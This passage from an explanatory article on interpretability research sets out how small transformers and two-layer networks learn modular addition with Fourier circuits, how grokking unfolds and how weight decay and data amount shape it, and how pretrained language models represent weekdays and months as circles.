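Muşat explains both grids and circles by forces between sums of two embeddings. Sums with the same answer attract each other and sums with different answers repel, which produces grids. Weight decay keeps the neurons' weights and biases small, so the boundaries between answers run outwards from the centre. Sums with the same answer then tend to point in the same direction, which favours circles.

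Muşat tested the idea by moving 17 particles under these forces alone, with no neural network. The particles formed the same shapes, and a stronger aligning force produced circles more often. Out of 100 simulations, none gave a circle at strength 0.5, 17 did at strength 1 and 56 did at strength 2. He based the formulas for the forces on a qualitative argument and did not derive them from the gradient. The simulations show that such forces are enough to produce circles, but not that they account for every step of training.

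The lottery mechanism fits a full transformer worst in the number of frequencies used. If 512 neurons each independently drew one of the 56 frequencies at p = 113, the chance that every frequency had at least one neuron would be over 99%. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 512 neurons but uses only five frequencies. The mechanism does match McCracken and colleagues' networks without a learned embedding, which use every frequency.

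A shared embedding could reduce the number of frequencies because when gradient descent enlarges a frequency in the embedding in response to one neuron, all the other neurons also receive a larger input at that frequency. If waves with larger amplitudes grow faster, a small early lead could then spread through the whole network, and the frequencies would compete for the embedding as well as for individual neurons. The equations for one-hot inputs can't be used to test this idea, because there each neuron has its own input weights.

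## Why the circuit can form after the examples are memorised

A network that fits every pair in a full addition table has solved the task. If researchers hold out part of the table, the network can also reach a low training loss by memorising the answers to the training pairs, because the loss doesn't penalise wrong answers to the held-out pairs. With pairs missing, the frequencies also no longer develop entirely separately, because the gradient depends partly on which pairs remain.

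### A long delay between fitting and generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained their main model on 3,830 pairs, 30% of the table. Each step of gradient descent used all the training pairs, so an epoch, or one pass through the training data, was a single step. Fuentes and colleagues reanalysed the released record of this run and found that the training loss fell below 0.001 by epoch 476, while the test loss rose to a peak at epoch 1,420. For thousands of epochs the model was perfect on its training sums and wrong on most others. Test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

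Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training examples. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks. It occurred in all five runs with Nanda and colleagues' standard settings.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The accuracy curves alone are consistent with the model learning the right algorithm suddenly and by chance at around epoch 10,000. To look for earlier progress, Nanda and colleagues measured how much each saved version of the model relied on the five key frequencies of the finished circuit.

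Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the logits. It is low if those waves are enough to give the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly for a model that has memorised its examples, but a lot for one that uses the circuit.

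The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Roughly flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the model is fitting its examples without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, training loss hardly moves but excluded loss rises, so the model is giving the same answers to its training sums but increasingly using the circuit to compute them. The sum of its squared weights falls at the same time, which is why the researchers attribute this phase to weight decay.

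In the cleanup phase, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the embedding and the map from neurons to logits become much sparser in frequency. The researchers measured this sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is near 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 if a few account for almost all of the total strength.

The four additional runs went through the same phases. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases came at different times. The measures can't be used to forecast those times, because they require the key frequencies, which the researchers read from the finished model. One variant avoids this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but it still gives no threshold at which generalisation should start.

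### Why accuracy lags behind the circuit

On a training pair, the stored answer and the circuit both raise the logit of the right number. On an unseen pair, the memorised part of the network still adds to every logit, but the amounts are unrelated to the right answer. The circuit has to outweigh this noise before it can determine the output. Keeping only the key frequencies made the partly trained model more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

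A steady change can produce a steep rise in accuracy. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer's logit a fixed amount above those of the 112 wrong answers, and the memorised part adds an independent random number to each logit. The largest of 112 such numbers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, so a small lead is usually not enough to keep the right answer on top.

| Circuit's lead, in standard deviations of the noise | Correct answers |
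|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 91% |

When a circuit has a quarter of the lead it needs for 91% accuracy, it gets only 8% of the answers right. The lead in this table also grows when the noise shrinks, so cleanup raises accuracy even if the circuit no longer changes.

The last two phases are not sharply separated. In the same run, Fuentes and colleagues found that the share of the variance in the logits explained by the key frequencies rose from 10% to 90% between epochs 5,400 and 11,400, a period that includes the boundary at epoch 9,400. This share rises when the circuit strengthens, but also when the memorised part shrinks. Test accuracy was already 51% at epoch 9,400. Test loss had completed 95% of its fall by epoch 9,830, so the sudden drop during cleanup is mainly a drop in orders of magnitude, to a final value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

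### How weight decay and the amount of data set the timing

Even at perfect accuracy, larger weights would lower the training loss further, but weight decay shrinks them, so training settles where the two effects balance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model ends up using the circuit because the circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights than memorising does. Each additional stored answer increases the total size of the weights needed for memorising, while the size needed for the circuit stays the same however many pairs the model sees.

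The experiments with weight decay support this. Without weight decay, a model trained on 30% of the pairs did not generalise, and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. With the standard strength of 1, grokking took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs. The appendix gives about 3,000 epochs for strength 0.3 and about 20,000 for strength 3, but these two numbers are probably swapped, because both the appendix text and the figure caption state that weaker weight decay slows grokking.

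Forms of regularisation other than weight decay can also lead to grokking. Dropout did so in all three runs at a rate of 20% and all three at 50%. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, never did. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it pushes the network to use few neurons, whereas the Fourier circuit needs many. Other researchers have seen grokking without any explicit regularisation, in runs with sudden instabilities called slingshots. Nanda and colleagues suspect that slingshots have a similar effect to weight decay, though many of their own one-layer models grokked without them.

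The amount of data matters at least as much. The table below combines their results for three moduli. The last column is the share of pairs multiplied by p, which equals the average number of training pairs in which a given number comes first.

| p | Share of pairs | Training pairs | Outcome at weight decay 1 | Pairs per first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | No generalisation | 16 |
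| 113 | 10–20% | 1,277–2,554 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs | 11–23 |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,830–6,385 | Grokking | 34–57 |
| 113 | 60–90% | 7,661–11,492 | Immediate generalisation | 68–102 |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,040–16,080 | No generalisation | 20–40 |
| 401 | 20–30% | 32,160–48,240 | Immediate generalisation | 80–120 |

Grokking occurs when the number of training pairs is in a middle range. With too few pairs, the weight penalty for memorising them is so small that the model never switches to the circuit, and with enough pairs, the circuit is the easier solution from the start. At p = 53, raising weight decay to 5 was enough to produce grokking, which fits the idea that the penalty for storing 843 answers is too small at the standard weight decay to remove them.

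The total number of pairs is a poor predictor of whether models with different moduli will generalise, since 16,080 pairs were too few at p = 401 and 3,830 were enough at p = 113. The number of pairs per first number is a better predictor, but an imperfect one. Models did not generalise with 40 pairs per number at p = 401, while 34 were enough at p = 113. Nanda and colleagues trained only a few models at most of these settings, so the exact limits are uncertain.

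### Memorising with imperfect waves

He and colleagues divide grokking into stages differently. They trained their two-layer ReLU network for p = 23 on 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2. For each neuron, they tracked how closely the output phase matched twice the input phase and how concentrated its weights were on a single frequency.

Their network adds its two inputs first, so it treats 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 identically. A pair whose mirror image is also in the training set therefore counts twice in the loss. The network fitted these pairs first, and its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it learned them too. By the end of memorisation it also answered about 70% of the test pairs correctly. Symmetry accounts for this figure, because a test pair of two different numbers has a 75% chance that its mirror image is in the training set. Pairs such as 5 + 5 have no mirror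 image, which lowers the expected accuracy to 72%. The network failed completely on pairs it had not seen in either order.

In the first of two generalisation stages, the weights kept growing and the test loss fell sharply. Each neuron's dominant frequency became stronger, while weight decay removed its other frequencies. In the second stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly raised test accuracy towards 100%.

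In both accounts, the network fits its examples first, and weight decay then removes what the circuit doesn't need. The Fourier structure also starts to develop before the network generalises fully in both accounts.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the memorised solution does not use the key frequencies, and the circuit later replaces it. In contrast, He and colleagues found that phases were already roughly aligned and frequencies more concentrated during memorisation, so they call the memorised solution a perturbed Fourier solution. In their account, the network generalises by cleaning up waves that already exist. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights falls before and during the drop in test loss, whereas in the two-layer network the weights are still growing when the test loss drops.

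The share of the pairs used for training could explain much of this. The transformer for p = 113 generalises without delay when trained on 60% of the pairs or more, so training on 75% may have strongly favoured waves from the beginning. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, modulus and strength of weight decay, and no run isolates any one of these differences.

### A geometric change that comes before the circuit

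Fuentes and colleagues looked for changes in the transformer that restricted and excluded loss would not reveal. They tracked the distortion described earlier with a coefficient that is 0 if the MLP turns a small circle of inputs into another circle, 1 if it flattens the circle into a line, and above 1 if it reverses the direction around it. They computed the coefficient's median for each key frequency at 500 checkpoints, one every 100 epochs.

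The middle value of the five medians was 0.939 at the start, which corresponds to an ellipse about 32 times as long as it is wide. It fell to 0.492 by epoch 200 and 0.391 by epoch 1,400, when memorisation ended. At epoch 40,000 it was 0.390, which corresponds to an ellipse about 2.3 times as long as it is wide. But the key frequencies explained very little of the variance in the logits until much later.

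| Quantity | Epoch 0 | Epoch 40,000 | Change complete by epoch 500 | Change complete by epoch 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, frequency 14 | 0.476 | 0.347 | −10% | 74.5% |
| Distortion, frequency 35 | 1.129 | 0.390 | 86% | 96.6% |
| Distortion, frequency 41 | 2.278 | 0.304 | 96% | 95% |
| Distortion, frequency 42 | 0.939 | 0.446 | 69% | 77% |
| Logit variance explained | 0.00005 | 0.969 | 1% | 2.9% |

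The table omits frequency 52 because its distortion only changed from 0.404 to 0.400, so a percentage of that change would mean little. Distortion at all the other frequencies fluctuated rather than falling steadily while the circuit formed, and at epoch 500 it was slightly worse at frequency 14 than at the start.

In this run, most of the fall in distortion happened while the model was memorising. It could be a side effect of fitting the training pairs, and the researchers make no causal claim. One way to check would be to see whether distortion also falls early in planes that the circuit doesn't use. The researchers measured 20 random planes, but only in the finished model. The typical distortion in those planes was 0.70, higher than at any key frequency, although three of the planes overlapped with the key frequencies.

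The evidence for the timing comes from a single training run. Fuentes and colleagues measured six other runs, but only at epochs 40,000 and 40,100. At epoch 40,000, 22 of the 30 frequencies they selected had a median between 0.30 and 0.45, and four were above 0.90. Low distortion is therefore common in finished models, but these measurements can't show when it develops.

### Finding features through the network's response to training

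Restricted loss and the distortion measure both require an analyst to know the key frequencies. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried to recover the features from the network's gradients. The empirical neural tangent kernel is a table that compares every input with every other. For inputs x and y and one output f of the network, the entry is

K(x, y) = sum over all weights W of (∂f(x)/∂W) · (∂f(y)/∂W)

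The kernel's entry for inputs x and y is large if a small weight change that raises the output for x also raises it for y. Each of the kernel's leading eigenvectors assigns one value to every input. These eigenvectors are the patterns in the output that small weight changes can alter most.

Lin first trained a network of 512 squaring neurons to add modulo 29, using 70% of the pairs. It grokked between epochs 75 and 100. In the trained network, the kernel's leading eigenvectors formed two blocks of 56. The first block matched waves in a and waves in b, and the second matched waves in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second block scored 26.5 for waves in a + b, compared with 1.8 for random vectors. This match was weak before training and rose smoothly, fastest at about the start of grokking. The first block's match existed before training because it follows from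 the kernel's structure.

The score of 26.5 shows that the kernel groups pairs by their sum, but it doesn't show that the kernel uses waves to represent the sum. Sums of the 28 cosine and sine waves for p = 29 can produce every pattern that depends only on a + b and averages to zero, so any other way of representing the sum would score equally well.

The test on a one-layer transformer is stricter. The network was trained on half of the pairs for p = 29 and had only two key frequencies, 1 and 12. For the attention output weights and both MLP matrices, the five leading eigenvectors of each layer's kernel scored about 3.9 out of 4 for the summed input waves at those frequencies, while random vectors scored about 0.15. The kernel did pick out particular frequencies here, although Lin had to know them to compute the score. She reports one run of each network in detail and says that other seeds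 gave qualitatively similar results.

### Fourier circuits without grokking

A Fourier circuit can form without grokking. He and colleagues' network formed one when trained on the full table, which left no unseen sums on which it could generalise late. The equations that describe how this circuit starts to form contain no weight decay, but the transformer trained on 30% of its table formed no circuit without it. Weight decay may therefore matter in grokking mainly because it removes a memorised solution, and less because the waves need it to grow.

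The transformers that generalised immediately support the same conclusion. Nanda and colleagues found key frequencies in the models trained on 60% to 90% of the table. The model trained on 70% of the pairs, for example, used frequencies 14, 15 and 26, and the corresponding cosines explained 99% of the variance in its logits. This is a closer fit than in the main model, which grokked.

Grokking can also occur on tasks that have no cycle. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. When they trained it on new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, with a sharp drop as the model learned each digit of the answer. When they trained it on only 700 examples, learning was also abrupt, but the test loss stayed high long after the training loss had fallen.

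## Small models on short cycles, named quantities and longer sums

Most of the transformers in which researchers have found Fourier circuits add modulo 59 or 113. Newer work uses similar moduli. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained transformers with up to 16 layers on moduli of 59, 97 and 113. Calendar cycles are much shorter than these primes, and some, such as 12 months and 24 hours, are not prime. A brief search found no small transformer trained directly on weekdays, months or hours, though such a study may exist.

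### Networks for cycles of calendar length

The closest results come from simpler networks, such as the one with 50 neurons that Wang and colleagues trained to add modulo 7. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on every cycle length from 2 to 22, which includes 7 and 12 but not 24. They combined these lengths with 21 widths, from 18 to 378 neurons, and sums of two to six numbers, making 2,205 runs in all. Each training step used 1,000 random sums, so when a network was learning to add two weekdays, each of the 49 pairs appeared about 20 times per step. This left no unseen pairs to test generalisation, and the researchers recorded how far the loss fell.

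The theory of training does cover calendar cycles. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that each neuron in a two-layer network with squaring activations almost surely ends up with a single frequency. The proof holds for cycles of any length and no longer needs all the waves to start at the same height. However, it assumes training on the full table and tracks only the directions of the weight vectors, not their growth.

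### What 49 pairs can reveal

A full table has 49 pairs for weekdays, 144 for months and 576 for hours. A layer of 512 neurons has enough for ten per pair of weekdays, so high accuracy on the full table is no evidence that the model learned an algorithm.

Testing on held-out pairs is less informative for weekdays than at p = 113, because a model that fails may have seen too few examples to generalise. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with standard weight decay did not generalise at p = 113 when trained on 23 or fewer pairs per first number, and the full weekday table has only seven. The minimum depends on the network, since the two-layer network for p = 23 learned the task from about 17 pairs per first number.

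Held-out accuracy can also overstate how well a model has generalised. A model that ignores the order of the two numbers, like the network for p = 23, can answer many held-out pairs because it has memorised the same pairs in reverse order. This helps less with prompts such as "five days after Thursday", because the day and the number of days are different words.

Finding waves in the logits also does little to distinguish a circuit from a lookup table. As with Lin's kernel, the full set of waves in a + b can match any representation of the sum, so the three weekday frequencies fit the logits of an accurate lookup table perfectly. At p = 113, five of the 56 frequencies can produce only a small part of the possible patterns, so a close fit is informative. Removing one weekday frequency from the logits is no better as a test, because two waves of equal height still single out the right answer,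 whether the logits came from a circuit or a table.

The neurons provide more evidence. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a neuron's Fourier fraction as the share of its variation over all pairs that depends only on a + b. For a neuron that responds to a single pair, as in a lookup table, this share is 1/(p + 1), or 12.5% for weekdays and 0.9% at p = 113. Short cycles weaken the contrast here too. Random input weights for the seven days have on average 61% of their variance at their strongest frequency, against 8% for 113 numbers. A convincing case for a weekday circuit would therefore also need to show that the phases follow the rule from the earlier sections, and to include interventions on the circles before the neurons combine them.

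The choice of held-out pairs also matters. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) repeated Zhong and colleagues' training at p = 59, but held out a 16-by-16 block of neighbouring pairs instead of random pairs. The five transformers still made errors inside the block. Exact rotation works the same way for every pair, so these networks had not learned it across the whole table. A block covering the same share of the weekday table would contain only four pairs.

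Tests of pretrained language models have the same difficulty. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 49 weekday combinations, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) doubles that number by including intervals of up to fourteen days.

### Two languages for the same numbers

Language models receive weekdays as words, which differ between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages. Each language has its own tokens for the numbers, the operation and the equals sign, but the model processes both with the same attention heads and neurons. The researchers trained on 30% of the pairs, the same ones in both languages, and analysed 20 models for each of five combinations of tasks.

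To test for Fourier circuits, the researchers picked the five strongest frequencies in the neurons' activations, separately for each language and task. When they kept only the average and these five frequencies, mean accuracy was between 94.1% and 100%, depending on the task and the training combination. When they removed the five and kept everything else, accuracy fell by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points on average, so the models depended on a few frequencies in both languages.

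Riemenschneider and Frank caution that the two languages need not use the same frequencies or the same complete circuit. Doubling every number preserves addition, since a + b = c implies 2a + 2b = 2c, so the second language's word for 3 could occupy the position of the first language's word for 6. Both languages would then use the same circle, but a wave at frequency k in the first would have frequency 2k in the second. Multiplying by other numbers and shifting the starting point also preserve addition, which gives 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible matchings between the two vocabularies, compared with 42 for a seven-day week.

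In the models trained only on addition, the two languages shared a space but did not represent the numbers in the same way. The researchers found the eight main directions in which each language's answers varied. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.944, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.216 between separately trained models. Removing one language's directions while the model worked in the other lowered accuracy by 98.9 points. But when the researchers used one language's number words to read the answer to a sum in the other, the result was right only 1.1% of the time, close to the 0.9% expected by chance.

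A second task can narrow down the matchings. Subtraction singles out zero, because a − a is always zero, and models trained on it aligned the two words for zero but few others. Choosing the larger of two numbers depends on their ordinary order, which leaves only the correct matching. Adding this task raised the average similarity between corresponding answers from 0.015 to 0.843, but reading answers across languages still worked only 12.5% of the time. Shared directions are therefore weak evidence that two vocabularies use one set of number representations.

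### Looking up a number before adding it

A problem can also contain variables whose values the model has to find before it can add them. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", with twelve variables and addition modulo 59. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single layer of 512 neurons. The researchers held back about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was held back, 1 + c with c = 3 was too.

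The model solved more than 98% of test problems with zero, one or two variables. Its accuracy was 99.4% on held-back number pairs and 99.6% when a variable appeared on a side of the sum where it had never appeared in training.

It solves "b + 19" in steps:

1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number receives a copy of the variable name before it, so 17 is now marked with b. The equals sign receives information about the two items to be added.
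2. In the second attention layer, the equals sign looks for a number whose mark matches b, and finds 17.
3. The same head passes the vectors for 17 and 19 to the equals sign, where they add up.
4. The neurons turn this combined vector into the answer.

When Exoo and colleagues fed the vectors for every pair of numbers directly into the last step, without any attention pattern, 99.94% of the answers were correct. The neurons' input was also nearly the same for "b + 4" with b = 3 as for "3 + 4". The model therefore uses the same adder for named quantities and plain numbers.

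In this adder, the input to a neuron closely matches cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), the form in Gromov's design. The paper's example neuron has frequency 11. Because the same linear map carries both numbers to the neurons, the input resembles the plain average in the pizza algorithm more than the products in the clock algorithm.

The adder formed first, and by about step 5,000 the model could add plain numbers but not variables. Accuracy with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the attention layers began to match names with values. The model improved again around step 15,000, when it learned to handle the variable b on the side where training had never placed it. A second run had similar jumps at other times, but the detailed analysis covers only one run.

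### Adding more than two numbers

In principle, longer sums work the same way on the circle, because each new number is one more rotation. Performing all the rotations in one layer of neurons is harder, because the addition formulas for a sum of L numbers involve products of L waves, one for each number.

Marchetti and colleagues study two-layer networks whose neurons raise their summed input to the power L. They represent each number k by shifting a fixed list of p values k steps. One-hot vectors are the special case where the list contains a single 1. As in the work of Kunin and colleagues, the weights start close to zero, and the neurons become active one group at a time.

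Raising a sum to the power L produces many terms, but only the product of all L inputs helps a neuron at the start. As with two numbers, a term that leaves one out can't predict the answer. The usefulness of a frequency is therefore proportional to

(size of its Fourier coefficient in the list)^(L + 1)

and the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of this quantity. Kunin and colleagues demonstrated the order for sums of two numbers on a cycle of 20. They built the list from waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the largest first. Longer sums exaggerate such differences. A coefficient twice as large makes a frequency 8 times as useful for two numbers and 32 times for four.

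One-hot vectors have equal coefficients, but on an even cycle the formula has an extra factor that favours the wave that only separates odd from even numbers. This factor is 1.4 for sums of two numbers and 2 for sums of three. The theory therefore implies that a network learning to add months from one-hot inputs would first learn frequency 6, which is this wave for a cycle of 12. Weekdays have no such frequency because their cycle is odd.

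The order in which networks learn frequencies also depends on their activation function. ReLU networks learned them in an order similar to that of the networks in the theory. So did tanh and GELU networks, except when tanh networks added two numbers and GELU networks added three. In those two cases, the activation function's Taylor expansion around zero has no term of the required power, and the networks seemed to learn several frequencies at once.

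### Width, depth and the cost of long sums

For two numbers, a pair of squaring neurons can multiply two waves x and y exactly, since

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

Each product still contains unwanted terms, which cancel when three products with suitably shifted phases are added. Six neurons are therefore enough for each frequency, and 18 for the week. The design described earlier needs nine per frequency. This one needs fewer because the two neurons in each pair already cancel some terms.

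Three numbers require cubes:

(x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³ = 24xyz

The number of neurons in a product doubles with every additional number, and it takes L + 1 products to cancel the unwanted terms. The total width is

(L + 1) · 2^(L − 1) · (number of distinct frequencies)

Marchetti and colleagues prove that this width is sufficient and that the doubling is unavoidable for exact products of this kind, but not that every neuron in the formula is necessary. In their 2,205 runs, the width at which networks learned the task grew in line with the formula.

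Li and colleagues showed earlier that 2^(2L − 2) · (p − 1) neurons are enough for the widest possible margin. The table compares the two widths for weekdays.

| Numbers added | Possible sums | Enough for exact outputs (Marchetti and colleagues) | Enough for the widest margin (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 343 | 48 | 96 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 120 | 384 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 288 | 1,536 |
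| 6 | 117,649 | 672 | 6,144 |

Marchetti and colleagues' formula grows more slowly, and they present it as an improvement. But the two results concern different goals, so the smaller network doesn't necessarily have the widest margin.

Li and colleagues' solution extends the phase rule from two numbers to L. Each neuron uses one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its L input phases. To check this, they trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, using half of the 4.9 million possible sums. Almost every neuron used a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. They also found cosine waves in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers trained on longer sums. Grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs grew.

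A network with more depth doesn't need such wide layers, because it can add two numbers and then add each later number to the result. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, by feeding the output of a two-number adder back into one of its inputs. For weekdays it needs 18 neurons however long the sum is, but a sum of L numbers takes L − 1 steps.

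A network with several layers can instead add in parallel. To add eight weekdays, it sums four pairs in the first layer, combines those four sums into two in the second, and adds the last two in the third. The layers have 72, 36 and 18 neurons, or 126 in total, while the formula for a single layer gives 3,456. Each frequency has its own set of neurons in every layer.

The researchers constructed these deep networks and do not prove that gradient descent finds them. They report partial evidence from trained recurrent networks, which learned frequencies one at a time and mostly kept them separate between steps. It is still unknown which of these methods a trained transformer would use for long sums.

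### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

Listing weekdays in the wrong order can hide the waves, as it can with the values in the transformer for multiplication modulo 113. If we list the days alphabetically, a perfect circle at frequency 1 appears to have 41% of its power at frequency 1, 15% at frequency 2 and 44% at frequency 3.

In the multiplication model, *The Discrete-Log Clock* found no neuron with more than 85% of its power at one frequency when the numbers were in their ordinary order. With the numbers reordered by discrete logarithm (the exponents of 3 described earlier), 496 of the 512 neurons passed that threshold. The embedding's four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Similar results held for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80% of the random seeds tried with the prime 113.

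With a composite modulus, no single reordering is enough. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be a rotation, because a rotation sends different numbers to different results. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their largest common factor with 165 and reordered each class separately. Within each of the larger classes, a subset of the available frequencies accounted for more than 94% of the embedding's power.

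## Circles for weekdays and months in pretrained language models

Large language models learn about weekdays and months from ordinary text rather than addition tables, but they also arrange them in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then tested whether the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B depend on the circles.

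### Finding the circles

Researchers often assume that a language model stores each concept along a single direction in its activations. A circle needs two directions, so Engels and colleagues searched for features with more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

Two dictionary vectors can describe a plane, but then almost every point on a circle in that plane needs both. Training penalises every extra vector in a sum, so the autoencoder tends to learn many vectors in the same plane, some of which point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors by direction, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

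In GPT-2, one group held the weekdays in calendar order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. The researchers also scored all 1,000 groups automatically on whether their shapes could be split into simpler features, and the weekday group ranked 9th, the month group 28th and the year group 15th. The same search found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

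The circles usually appear in a group's second and third principal components. Principal components are the directions in which a set of points varies most, ordered from most variation to least. The first component reflects how strongly the feature is active. That strength also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them addition problems. The prompts for weekdays were of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with intervals of one to seven days. The prompts for months were similar, with intervals of one to twelve months. The researchers took the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer.

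| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months but can't do modular addition with them. Llama and Mistral can do it with calendar words, but both fail when the same sums are written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

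### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues changed the model's internal representation of the starting day and measured how the answer changed. They reduced the activations at the word for the day to their five leading principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its position on a circle at frequency 1. They then moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model computes the answer from the day's position on the circle, moving Monday to Wednesday in "two days from Monday" should change the answer from Wednesday to Friday.

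In the early layers of both models, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying in all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position of the prompt.

The researchers also moved the activation to points that don't correspond to any day, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle largely determined the answer.

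The probe alone would be weak evidence for a circle. If a model stored the seven days as unrelated directions, they would span six dimensions around their average. A probe using five of those dimensions could reproduce about five-sixths of the variance of any arrangement, including a circle in calendar order. But at many layers, the two leading components show the circle without any probe.

The plane that the sparse autoencoder found is a stricter test, because the autoencoder wasn't given the calendar order. A probe that starts from two dimensions can rotate and stretch the points, but it can't put scrambled days in order. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within this plane put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's circle. The autoencoder's plane also worked in layer 6, with a difference of 2.32, but the layer 8 probe had no effect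 there.

These interventions show that a position on the circle gives the later layers enough information to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. They don't rule out other records of the day in the model, because the researchers averaged out any such records to keep them from interfering.

The interventions also leave open how the model adds. They change the day but not the number of days. If an intervention changes Monday to Wednesday and the model has to add two days, it would answer Friday whether it rotates two steps around the circle, reads "Wednesday" from the circle and looks up the answer in a table of 49 entries, or converts the day to an ordinary number and adds two.

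### Why text alone can produce a circle

GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, so that skill can't explain its circles. A simpler explanation starts from how often words appear near each other.

Word embedding algorithms such as word2vec learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences. If P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities, a useful measure is

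score(i, j) = log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)))

which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The algorithms choose the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors approximates their score.

Suppose the score for two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Monday and Tuesday then have the same score as Sunday and Monday. There are four possible distances, from 0 to 3, with scores c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃. Monday's row in the table of scores is

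c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₃, c₂, c₁

and each following row is the one above it, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix.

Multiplying this matrix by a wave gives the same wave back at a different height. Let w = 2πk/7 and give each day j the value cos(wj). The entry for day i in the product is

c₀ cos(wi) + c₁(cos(w(i + 1)) + cos(w(i − 1))) + c₂(cos(w(i + 2)) + cos(w(i − 2))) + c₃(cos(w(i + 3)) + cos(w(i − 3)))

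The two cosines at distance d add up to 2 cos(wd) cos(wi), so the whole sum equals λ cos(wi), where

λ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(w) + 2c₂ cos(2w) + 2c₃ cos(3w)

The sine wave gives the same λ. The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of the matrix, and each frequency has a cosine and a sine of equal strength, which together form a circle. If no λ is negative, vectors that reproduce the scores exactly place day n at

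√(2λ/7) · (cos(wn), sin(wn))

in the plane for each frequency, and also share a constant.

For example, suppose the score halves with each day of distance, so that the four values are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Frequency | λ | Radius of the circle | Share of the variance between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 16.7% |

The two leading components of these vectors place the seven days in order around a circle, even though the algorithm has no addition task. Frequency 1 is the strongest because the score for a pair of days falls steadily with the distance between them. If all pairs of different days had the same score, the three frequencies would be equally strong and no circle would stand out.

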